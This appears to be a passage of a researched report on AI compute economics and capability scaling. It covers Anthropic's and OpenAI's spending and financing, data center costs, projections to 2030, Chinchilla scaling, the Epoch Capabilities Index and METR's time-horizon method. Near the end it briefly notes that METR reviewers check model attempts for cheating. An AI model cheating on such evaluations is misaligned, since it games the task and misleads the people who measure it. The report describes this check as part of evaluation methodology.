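Inference takes a much larger share at Anthropic than at the two Chinese firms because Anthropic has far more paying customers. Staff take a smaller share at all three companies than in most of the models that Cottier and colleagues examined, even though these figures cover all employees, not just researchers. Cottier and colleagues were right to warn in 2024 against extrapolating their staff shares, as compute has since become the main expense by a wide margin.

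A safety requirement looks more affordable when its cost is compared with a developer's total spending rather than with the cost of one training run. A $10 million test would add 2% to the estimated cost of Grok 4's training run, but only about 0.1% to Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Its spending grew about 4-fold a year. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.9 billion, 3.8 times the $2.3 billion that EconoTimes reported for the first half of 2025. Growth sped up in the third quarter, when spending was 4.8 times its level a year earlier, based on figures in MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

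Revenue grew even faster. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to the company's amended prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). For every dollar of revenue, Anthropic spent two dollars on compute in the first half of 2025 and a little under 60 cents in the third quarter of 2026.

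The company nevertheless made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second, its only profitable quarter of the last seven. Its third-quarter expenses of $17.5 billion included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its net loss of $23.3 billion is a poor guide to what AI costs, because most of it came from an accounting rule. Anthropic has issued notes that convert into shares, and when the company becomes more valuable, it must record the increase in the notes' value as a loss.

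Anthropic mainly blamed the operating loss on computing power bought under short-term agreements, which came to $5 billion according to MarketWatch. It said in the filing that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. This is direct evidence that spending is an imperfect measure of compute. Some of the 4.8-fold rise in spending paid for higher prices rather than more chips, so Anthropic's computing power may have grown more slowly than its bill. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion in total, mostly for compute and infrastructure, partly to replace this expensive capacity.

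Most of the money went into research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that less than a third of the compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. Kahn put the cost of serving them at $2.4 billion, up 135% from a year earlier. If all of that was compute, the share of the bill spent on serving customers fell from about 44% to 27% in a year, while the rest of the bill rose fivefold, from $1.3 billion to $6.5 billion. Customers' payments have allowed Anthropic to spend far more on developing new models, so its research effort has, if anything, grown faster than its total compute bill.

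### OpenAI's bill and the quality of the figures

OpenAI has not published accounts like these. According to Epoch AI, it has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and its compute spending grows about 3-fold a year, which would put its 2025 spending at about $17 billion. Epoch AI's earlier estimates, that OpenAI spent about $9 billion on research compute in 2025 and used about half of its computing power for research, imply a similar total. The $50 billion is a plan, and actual spending could be higher or lower.

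Anthropic's figures for 2026 are firmer because they come from a securities filing, and investors can sue over false statements in one. The $433 million for 2023 probably comes from the same filing, because a company of Anthropic's size has to include three years of results. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, still contained a preliminary prospectus, so details could change. News reports can also misstate what is in a filing. Kahn, for instance, reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research in the first half of 2026, which is more than the company's entire compute bill for those months. The figure probably includes researchers' pay.

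Press reports of unpublished figures are the weakest source, but the filing supports two of them. Epoch AI's breakdown for 2025, drawn from The Information, implies that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute that year. The filing shows about $4.4 billion for the first nine months, which leaves a plausible $2.4 billion for the last three. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites press reports that put Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is equivalent to $68 billion a year.

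You and Bye put OpenAI's annualized revenue at over $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. Anthropic's lead is smaller than it looks, because when a customer buys access to a model through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the share it receives from the cloud company.

Even so, the companies seem to be in quite different positions. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 1.7 times its compute bill. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year at the start of 2026 and had only about doubled by August, so its revenue for the full year will probably be less than $50 billion. That would not cover its compute bill, let alone its other costs, and OpenAI would have to make up the difference with money from investors or lenders.

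## Who pays for data centers, and how far costs can rise

A data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $38 billion up front and takes about two years to build. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their capacity, so their spending can keep growing only as long as cloud companies, banks, insurers and private lenders are willing to pay for chips and buildings in advance.

### What a gigawatt costs

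One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear power plant. Quartz (2026) reported that five data centers of at least that size were due to start up in 2026, and that the fastest, Colossus 2, was planned to reach one gigawatt within 12 months.

Epoch AI estimates that a typical American site full of Nvidia's Blackwell servers costs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to run. To add the two, Epoch AI converts the up-front cost into a yearly one, much as a mortgage spreads out the price of a house. Every $1 billion of servers and network equipment costs about $240 million a year, including a return for the investors, and every $1 billion of buildings costs about $130 million, because buildings last longer. The total comes to $8.5 billion a year.

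Electricity makes up about 7% of that total, or $590 million a year, under Epoch AI's assumptions (equipment that draws 71% of its maximum power on average, 14% extra for cooling and other overhead, and a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour). If the price of power doubled, computing would cost only 7% more. Data center owners can therefore easily afford to outbid most other users for electricity, so a shortage affects them mainly through delays.

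Chip lifespan matters far more. The site costs about $7 billion a year if the chips stay useful for seven years, and about $13 billion if they last only three.

### The technology companies' budgets

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to calculations from their results in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). For the full year, Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, for a total of $720–740 billion. Not all of this goes to AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter.

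Forecasts of spending in 2027 range from $1 trillion to more than $1.5 trillion, partly because they cover different companies. Fitzgerald, a consultant and angel investor, thinks the same four will probably spend $1 trillion unless the industry deliberately slows down. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the consensus among financial analysts at $1.1 trillion. ("Hyperscalers" are the companies with the largest networks of data centers.) Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports the highest forecast, from the research firm TrendForce, whose total includes Oracle and four Chinese companies.

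All these forecasters have some financial interest in the boom. Vanguard's funds own shares in the companies, many analysts work for banks that arrange the companies' borrowing, and TrendForce sells research to the chip and server industry. Their recent forecasts have been too low, even though these interests might favor high ones. Analysts' consensus forecast for 2026 spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). This is a reason to be careful with Vanguard's forecast that spending will stay flat at $1.1–1.2 trillion from 2027 to 2030. The flat line may only mean that analysts are reluctant to forecast growth that far ahead.

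### How Anthropic got $50 billion of infrastructure

In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans for $50 billion of computing infrastructure in the United States. Its revenue was then running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, almost none of which Anthropic borrowed in its own name. The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs, which Broadcom helps to design. The deal works like this:

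1. Anthropic signs a five-year lease for the chips.
2. The financiers set up a company, AI XPV Platform, that does nothing except own the chips. Such a company is a special-purpose vehicle. Because it holds only the lease, the chips and the debt, lenders can see exactly what stands behind their loans.
3. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, together with Blackstone and several banks, lend this company the money. They pay it out in about 16 installments as the equipment arrives, so the debt never gets far ahead of the value of the chips.
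4. The company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent covers the interest and gradually repays the loans.
5. Broadcom promises to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. It doesn't lend the money itself, but it makes the deal possible because it profits from selling the equipment.

The interest rates give some idea of what Broadcom's guarantee is worth. It covers $30 billion of the debt, of which $24 billion pays 5.75% interest and $6 billion pays one percentage point more than US government bonds. The other $4.5 billion has no guarantee and pays 8.5%, which is 2.75 points more than the $24 billion loan. On $24 billion, that difference comes to $660 million a year. The guarantee alone must be worth less than that, because the guaranteed lenders also get their money back before the others.

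The buildings are financed in a similar way, but with more companies involved. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of data centers at five sites. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the buildings from them, Anthropic pays Fluidstack, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack fails to pay. At one site, Lake Mariner, the lenders still charge 7.75% interest. They lent the money before the buildings existed, and Google's support for each lease begins only when that lease starts. Chips and buildings together cost at most $45 billion per gigawatt, close to the earlier estimate of $44 billion in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

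A second, larger chip deal followed in October 2026. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes another special-purpose vehicle that will buy chips and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. Broadcom again supports the loans that are repaid first. The deal brings the known financing to more than $110 billion.

Some of the financing is getting more expensive. A week before the announcement, *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return* (Chang, 2026) described what was almost certainly the same deal, for about 1.5 gigawatts of TPUs. A total return of more than 10% can include more than interest, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 8.5% that the riskiest lenders got in the first deal, but it doesn't suggest that lenders have become more relaxed.

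Broadcom also lends to Anthropic directly, by letting it postpone rent for chips. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement, attached to Anthropic's prospectus, under which Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of IOUs in place of rent. The IOUs normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter instead of paying in cash. At that rate, $1 billion of postponed rent would grow to $1.56 billion in five years.

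### Who loses if demand falls short

Anthropic's shareholders would lose first, because the company owes much of its rent whether or not it uses the chips, while its customers have promised to spend very little. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and Kahn reports that at the end of June it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver. Anthropic has been trying to move large customers onto multi-year contracts with minimum payments by offering them lower prices.

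If Anthropic could no longer pay the rent, other companies would lose money. Suppose it defaulted on the first chip deal with all $34.5 billion outstanding and the chips sold for $15 billion. The guaranteed lenders, who are owed $30 billion, would get all the proceeds, and Broadcom would have to pay them the other $15 billion. The lenders of the remaining $4.5 billion would get nothing from the sale. Broadcom could instead take over the chip lease and look for another tenant, and Google could do the same with the data center lease at Lake Mariner.

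These protections work well if only Anthropic is in trouble. They'd be weaker in an industry-wide slump, because other companies would be selling used chips at the same time, and Broadcom and Google would have to honor their guarantees just as their own AI sales were falling.

### Anthropic's commitments and the fourfold trend

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic reported $895.4 billion of commitments, with about $447.5 billion due by the end of 2030. Eight days later, the company raised the total to $900.9 billion and the amount due by the end of 2030 to $451.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

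Anthropic's commitments are huge for a company of its size. Alphabet had about $1.1 trillion of purchase commitments and future leases at the end of September, according to Fitzgerald, but its revenue is running at about half a trillion dollars a year. Alphabet's commitments therefore equal roughly two years of its revenue, while Anthropic's equal about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

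Even so, the contracts cover far less than Anthropic would spend if its computing bill kept growing 4-fold a year. The bill would rise from an annual rate of about $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026 to $160 billion in the third quarter of 2027 and $640 billion in the third quarter of 2028. The commitments before 2031 average about $106 billion a year.

Anthropic has committed $70.7 billion for the 12 months to September 2027, which is about two thirds of the roughly $103 billion it would owe for those months on the 4-fold trend. This comparison is approximate because payments may fall due at different times from when they count as expenses. By the second half of 2028, existing contracts would cover less than a fifth of the costs on that trend.

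Anthropic's capacity commitments are closer to a minimum than a forecast of its growth. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company arranges capacity for a low-growth scenario, around the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. Even so, the commitments have been rising quickly. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report on a confidential draft of the prospectus, gave a figure of at least $518 billion for six partners in September. Anthropic can also rent capacity at short notice, as it did in the third quarter. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that the company expects to pay another $150–175 billion under agreements that are left out of the total because they have no fixed price.

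This minimum could fall, though, because about $213.8 billion of the November 2 total comes from agreements that someone can still terminate, or that depend on conditions such as a supplier finding financing or getting regulatory approval. Without those agreements, the total is about $680 billion.

Anthropic plans to pay with revenue and new money from investors. In November it set terms for a stock-market listing that would raise up to $64 billion, which is less than the amount due over the next year.

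### What could slow the growth

Developers have been able to grow faster than the chip industry because they started with a small share of its output. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The computing power installed in 2025 was 2.7 times that installed in 2024, and the world's total stock roughly tripled. If the two companies keep quadrupling their compute while the world's stock triples each year, their combined share will grow by a third each year, from 20% to about 40% in two and a half years and to more than 80% in five. After that they can grow only as fast as the world's chip supply.

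The supply of chips depends on spending that already strains the largest companies in the world. Capital expenditure at the five largest hyperscalers has grown about 70% a year since 2023 and the cash from their operations only about 23%, by Epoch AI's estimate. The trend lines were due to cross around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more than their operations brought in, although on Epoch AI's trends Alphabet and Meta had until 2027. (Alphabet's quarter was unusual because it also paid a European fine and built up stocks of chips for sale.)

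The companies are still profitable because accounting rules spread the cost of a server over its working life, but they have begun to raise outside money. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reported that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares. Meta is paying only 20% of the cost of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, which it will then lease.

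Epoch AI argues from these figures that 4-fold growth in frontier compute can't last unless AI transforms the economy. Worldwide capital expenditure on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of US GDP. Chips get only roughly 30% more cost-effective each year. Once developers can't take over any more of the compute that others use, spending would therefore have to more than double every year to sustain 4-fold growth. Even exact doubling from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, which is about a quarter of today's US GDP and more than an economy growing at normal rates could pay for.

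The timing is much less certain than the arithmetic, because Epoch AI considers its estimates of each developer's share tentative. Progress could continue even if spending stayed flat, because the stock of chips would keep growing for years and each new generation would be better than the last.

Three months later, Epoch AI argued that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. This is compatible with the earlier argument, because Epoch AI's is about the next couple of years and the earlier one is about what follows. Investors lent nearly $50 billion against the promises of a company with $9 billion in revenue, some without a guarantee. The $63 billion deal has since strengthened Epoch AI's case. Apollo (2026) presented the first deal as the start of a program to finance more than 20 gigawatts of capacity for frontier developers.

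Broadcom seems less likely to guarantee all of that. At the first deal's price, 20 gigawatts of chips would require up to $690 billion of debt, and Broadcom would guarantee about $600 billion if it supported the same share as before. It would never be exposed to the full amount at once, because developers would be repaying the early loans while suppliers delivered the later chips. Still, lenders will eventually have to rely mainly on the developers' ability to pay, and the unguaranteed loans so far have been small and relatively expensive.

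Physical shortages may limit growth before money does. OpenAI and Anthropic were each on course for 5–6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, according to forecasts that Epoch AI cites. At $8.5 billion per gigawatt, a company spending $640 billion a year would use about 75 gigawatts. Epoch AI calculates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that 30 gigawatts would take about half of France's power and 90% of Britain's. The United States and China could accommodate more, but a large site there still needs a grid connection, permits and transformers. That is partly why Anthropic's buildings are spread over five sites whose owners already had access to power.

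Memory is another bottleneck. Fast memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips by May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024. Only three companies supply it, and *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports that shortages have given them unprecedented power over prices. The memory also has to go into the same package as the processor, a delicate step that few factories can do at scale, so a shortage of packaging capacity can delay chips even when every component is available.

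Supply already appears tight. Microsoft lowered its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, and the price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of the year. Part of the growth in spending therefore comes from higher prices, as it did at Anthropic.

### Is it too much?

*AI Capex Arms Race* sets out the case that the industry is overbuilding. Direct revenue from AI covers only about 15% of capital expenditure on AI. David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia calculated that the industry would need $600 billion of revenue a year to justify its infrastructure, when it was earning perhaps $50–100 billion. The cost of running a model of a given ability is falling quickly, so today's chips could lose their value well before their owners finish paying for them.

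The best reply is how fast revenue has grown. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue rose from $787 million in 2025 to more than $11.5 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips*. Quarterly growth slowed from more than 100% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but that pace would still multiply revenue 4.7 times in a year. Anthropic and OpenAI together now take in more than $100 billion a year, which is above the top of the range that Cahn's critique allowed for the whole industry. But the infrastructure has grown too, so the revenue needed to justify it must now be well over $600 billion.

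The cloud companies' results also seem to support the optimists, but this evidence overlaps with the developers' own growth. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter and that revenue at Microsoft's Azure rose 48%. Microsoft's chief financial officer told analysts that demand still exceeded supply. Some of the cloud revenue, however, is rent from Anthropic and OpenAI, and some of that rent comes out of money that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have invested in them. What businesses and consumers pay for AI is a better guide to whether the demand is real. Shareholders also seem divided. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after its results, while Microsoft's rose about 4%.

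Much of the disagreement is over how long a chip keeps earning money. On Epoch AI's figures, a gigawatt of data center capacity costs nearly twice as much per year if the equipment lasts three years instead of seven. Alphabet assumes its servers will last six years. Rising rental prices suggest that older chips are still in demand, although that could change once supply catches up.

If the pessimists are right, investors will lose money, but the chips will still exist, and new owners could buy them cheaply and rent them out for less. The railways built in Britain's investment mania of the 1840s kept running after many of their shareholders had lost their savings. A crash would therefore slow the growth of frontier compute, probably sharply, without reducing the compute already available to train and run models.

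### Three paths to 2030

The three paths below start with one leading developer spending $40 billion a year on computing in late 2026. They assume that a gigawatt of capacity will still cost $38 billion to build and $8.5 billion a year to use. They also assume that the cost of the largest training run starts at the estimated $590–940 million for GPT-6 Astra and grows at the same rate as the developer's computing spending.

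| Path | Assumptions | Yearly compute bill in late 2030 | Capacity | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | The developer pays only for what Anthropic has already contracted, about $117 billion a year on average after September 2027 | About $120 billion | 14 gigawatts | $2–3 billion |
| Middle | Hyperscalers spend $4.6 trillion from 2027 to 2030, as analysts expect, and two leading developers use two thirds of the capacity it buys | About $340 billion | 40 gigawatts | $5–8 billion |
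| Fast | The bill grows 4-fold a year until late 2028, then doubles each year | About $2.6 trillion | 300 gigawatts | $38–60 billion |

The middle path counts all of the hyperscalers' spending as spending on AI data centers, which is too high, but it leaves out chips bought before 2027 and chips owned by special-purpose companies. These errors may roughly cancel.

If the cost of training runs kept growing at past rates, the largest run would cost more than on the middle path. At the growth rate that Cottier and colleagues measured, 2.4-fold a year, it would cost $20–31 billion in late 2030. At Epoch AI's newer rate of 3.5-fold a year, it would cost $90–140 billion. That is above even the fast path, so developers would have to devote a larger share of their compute to single runs. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports an Epoch AI projection that one data center could soon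 cost $200 billion. Using all of it for six months would cost about $22 billion, between the middle and fast paths.

The slow path is probably too low, since it requires Anthropic to sign no new contracts for four years after adding hundreds of billions of dollars' worth in a few months. On the fast path, one company would spend the equivalent of 8% of today's US GDP on computing in 2030. That would make sense only if AI were already producing far more than it cost, and chip factories and power grids would have to expand far faster than they ever have. Spending near the middle path, or moderately above it, looks most likely. It would still grow about 70% a year, but much more slowly than it does now. Most of the slowdown would come after 2027, as the leading developers ran out of other companies' compute to take over.

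## How capability has risen with compute

Since late 2024, the best AI models have gained about 20 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, for every tenfold increase in training compute. Twenty points is the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model in mid-2024, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released a little over a year later. But developers also improved their methods over that period, so compute caused only part of the gain. Comparisons between models built the same way suggest that compute accounted for between two fifths and three quarters of it.

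### Ten times the compute, slightly less error

Compute has its most predictable effect on the task that developers train models on first, which is predicting the next token of a text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They found that one formula described the errors well:

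L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error per token on text it hasn't seen. If the model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its error on that token is −ln p, which is 0 if the model was certain of the right answer and 0.69 if it gave even odds. The other symbols are:

- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next.
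- A/N^α is the extra error that comes from the model being too small. A sets its size, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the extra error that comes from having too little training text. B and β do the same jobs here as A and α.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9×10^23 FLOP. The formula gives it an error of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. They advised developers with more compute to increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, so ten times the compute means multiplying each by √10, or about 3.2. The error then falls to 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118, or about 1.86.

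Ten times the compute therefore cuts the error by a little under 4%. The typical probability the model gives the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%. The part of the error that training can remove falls by 29%, but the next tenfold increase would remove less in absolute terms. The exact numbers are open to dispute. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), by Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, reconstructed the underlying data and got different constants. With those constants, the same tenfold increase cuts the error by less than 3%.

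Nobody can tell from these numbers which abilities a model will have. L is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are ordinary words that a small model already predicts fairly well. Learning to multiply large numbers would barely change the average, because so little text contains multiplication. Abilities that need many steps can appear quite suddenly. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% raises its success rate on a ten-step task from about 35% to about 90%. This is one reason for the jumps in skill that Anderljung and colleagues warned about.

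### Putting many tests on one scale

Researchers measure what a model can do by testing it, but a test cannot measure further improvement once scores are close to 100%. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by linking tests together. Suppose models A and B both took an easy test, and B and C both took a hard one. A and C have no test in common, but B's two results show how much harder the second test was, which makes A and C comparable. In its basic form, the index treats each score as

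score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − d)))

where C is the model's capability, d is the test's difficulty and s is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. A computer finds the values of C, d and s that best fit all the scores at once. Epoch AI then sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

On this scale, the best models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. Among non-reasoning models, Epoch AI found a gain of 6 points a year. Each rate is the slope of a straight line fitted to the models that set a record when they came out, 13 reasoning models and 10 others.

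The comparison between non-reasoning and reasoning models is partly a comparison between two periods, because their trend lines overlap for only a few months. The non-reasoning line runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and Epoch AI counts every later model as a reasoning model. In earlier work using data going back to December 2021, Epoch AI found a similar change in pace, from about 8 points a year to about 15, and dated it to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. The data from before 2023 are very uncertain, however.

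The index is too imprecise to rank models that are close together. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, scored 161.7, well inside that range. In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method, which, according to its *Our latest work*, gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. Epoch AI's dashboard, updated a day later, still showed a rise of 14 points a year.

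### How much of the rise is due to compute

The figure of 20 points per tenfold increase in training compute is the yearly gain in capability divided by the yearly growth in compute. Capability rises 14 points a year, and training compute for frontier language models grows 5-fold a year, which is 0.7 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. The same calculation for the non-reasoning models gives less than 9 points. If compute alone determined capability, the ratio should have stayed the same, but it more than doubled without a matching acceleration in compute growth.

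Some models also don't fit the pattern. GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but scored higher, at 150 compared with 137.6. Grok 4 had the largest known training run when it came out in July 2025, but it scored 146.9, about the same as OpenAI's o3 from three months earlier.

A fairer test of compute's effect compares models of different sizes that one developer built at the same time with the same methods. Meta trained the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on the same amount of text, so the larger one took ten times the compute. The larger model scored 113.6 and the smaller 98.4, a gain of 15 points. With Llama 3.1, the largest version took about 50 times as much compute as the smallest and scored 13.6 points more, which is 8 points per tenfold increase in compute.

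At 8 to 15 points per tenfold increase, fivefold annual growth in compute would add roughly 6 to 10 points a year, or 40–75% of the recent gain. The lower figure seems more plausible, because total progress before reasoning models was only about 6 points a year, and better methods must have supplied some of that. These estimates are rough, since the scores of the smaller Llama models are uncertain by 6 points or more in either direction, and none of the models was close to today's frontier. They still support the second link in the chain, because more compute improved the models even when nothing else changed.

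### Better methods and algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. Researchers usually estimate its growth by collecting the prediction errors of models from different years and fitting a formula like Hoffmann and colleagues', with an extra term that makes each parameter and token count for more as time passes. Using more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given error had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore grew about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

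Another way is to compare two models with similar abilities. Microsoft's Phi-4, from December 2024, scored 131 on the ECI, slightly above GPT-4's 126 in March 2023. Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 8.4×10^23 FLOP of training compute, about a 24th of the estimate for GPT-4. A 24-fold reduction in 21 months is about 6-fold a year. This probably overstates the progress, because Microsoft trained Phi-4 partly on text generated by a larger OpenAI model, and the Phi-4 figure excludes the compute used for that model. The estimate for GPT-4 could also be badly wrong.

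Gains in efficiency multiply the growth in physical compute. If compute grows 5-fold a year and methods become 3 times as efficient, a developer's "effective compute" grows 15-fold, or 1.18 tenfold steps a year. Dividing 14 points a year by 1.18 gives about 12 points per tenfold step, in the middle of the range from the Llama models. But this match may be a coincidence, because the same calculation for the years before reasoning models gives only 5 points per step.

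Multiplying the two growth rates assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at any scale, but Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that some methods save proportionally more at larger scales. They tested known improvements on small models, added published estimates for others, and could explain less than 100-fold of a supposed 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Most of the missing gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. Including that effect raised the gain they could explain to about 6,930-fold.

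Suppose the removable error falls in proportion to C^(−a) with an old method and C^(−b) with a new one, where C is compute. To match the new method, the old one needs compute proportional to C^(b/a). If b is 20% larger than a, the ratio of the old method's compute to the new method's grows about 1.6-fold with every tenfold increase in C. A frontier developer would therefore see a large benefit from the new method where a small laboratory would see little.

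This matters if spending slows. Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that progress in algorithms might be much slower if developers could not keep scaling up training, because some useful methods appear only at new scales. On the previous section's middle path for spending, budgets grow about 70% a year. If chips keep improving at their recent rate, compute would then grow about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.4 of a tenfold step.

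At 12 points per step, the index would rise by about 11 points a year if methods kept improving 3-fold a year anyway, or by about 8 points if their improvement slowed in proportion to compute. Both rates are slower than today's but faster than the rate before reasoning models. Neither estimate allows for AI systems speeding up the research themselves.

### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

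Reinforcement learning can add a lot of capability for very little extra training compute. In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a conventional model, DeepSeek-V3. It then used reinforcement learning to turn the same base model into a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, released less than a month later. V3 scored 133.1 on the ECI and R1 scored 139.7, a gain of nearly 7 points. DeepSeek reported that the extra training cost about $294,000, or about 5% of the $5.6 million it reported for V3. At 8 to 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, the same gain from ordinary scaling would have needed about three to seven times the compute.

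Such large gains for so little investment are available mainly when a technique is new. Developers soon put far more resources into this one, as xAI did with Grok 4. Davidson attributes some of the recent speed-up to such progress having been easier to make than before. If so, the rise of 14 points a year may partly reflect the easy early gains from a new method.

Inference weakens the link further, because a trained model can perform better if its user pays for more compute. OpenAI's "Pro" models spend more compute on each answer than the standard versions. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3 points higher on the ECI than GPT-5.5, equivalent to about eleven weeks of frontier progress. The difference was smaller for earlier models, at 1.8 points for GPT-5.2 and 0.3 for GPT-5.

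More attempts help most when there is a way to pick out the right answer. If a model solves a problem on 20% of its tries, it has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. A programmer with an automatic test for the code can use it to find a working solution, but someone who wants the best of ten essays still has to read them all.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured in operations grew 2.6-fold. Agents also depend on how fast chips can fetch data from memory and exchange it with each other, so a count of operations misses some of the gains from better hardware.

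Reinforcement learning also seems to explain where progress has sped up. In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of capability, at about the time the first reasoning models appeared. The exception was WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model gets only five chances to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on conditions like these, which fits the explanation. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

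### How long a task a model can complete

Readers can't tell from an ECI score what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a more concrete measure, the length of task a model can complete about half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a human expert. A model with a "50% time horizon" of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours, though the model usually finishes several times faster.

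METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the measurement works:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a computer can score.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do them as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
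3. The model attempts each task six times, with tools for running code. Reviewers check for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve for the chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer, and reads off where it crosses 50%.

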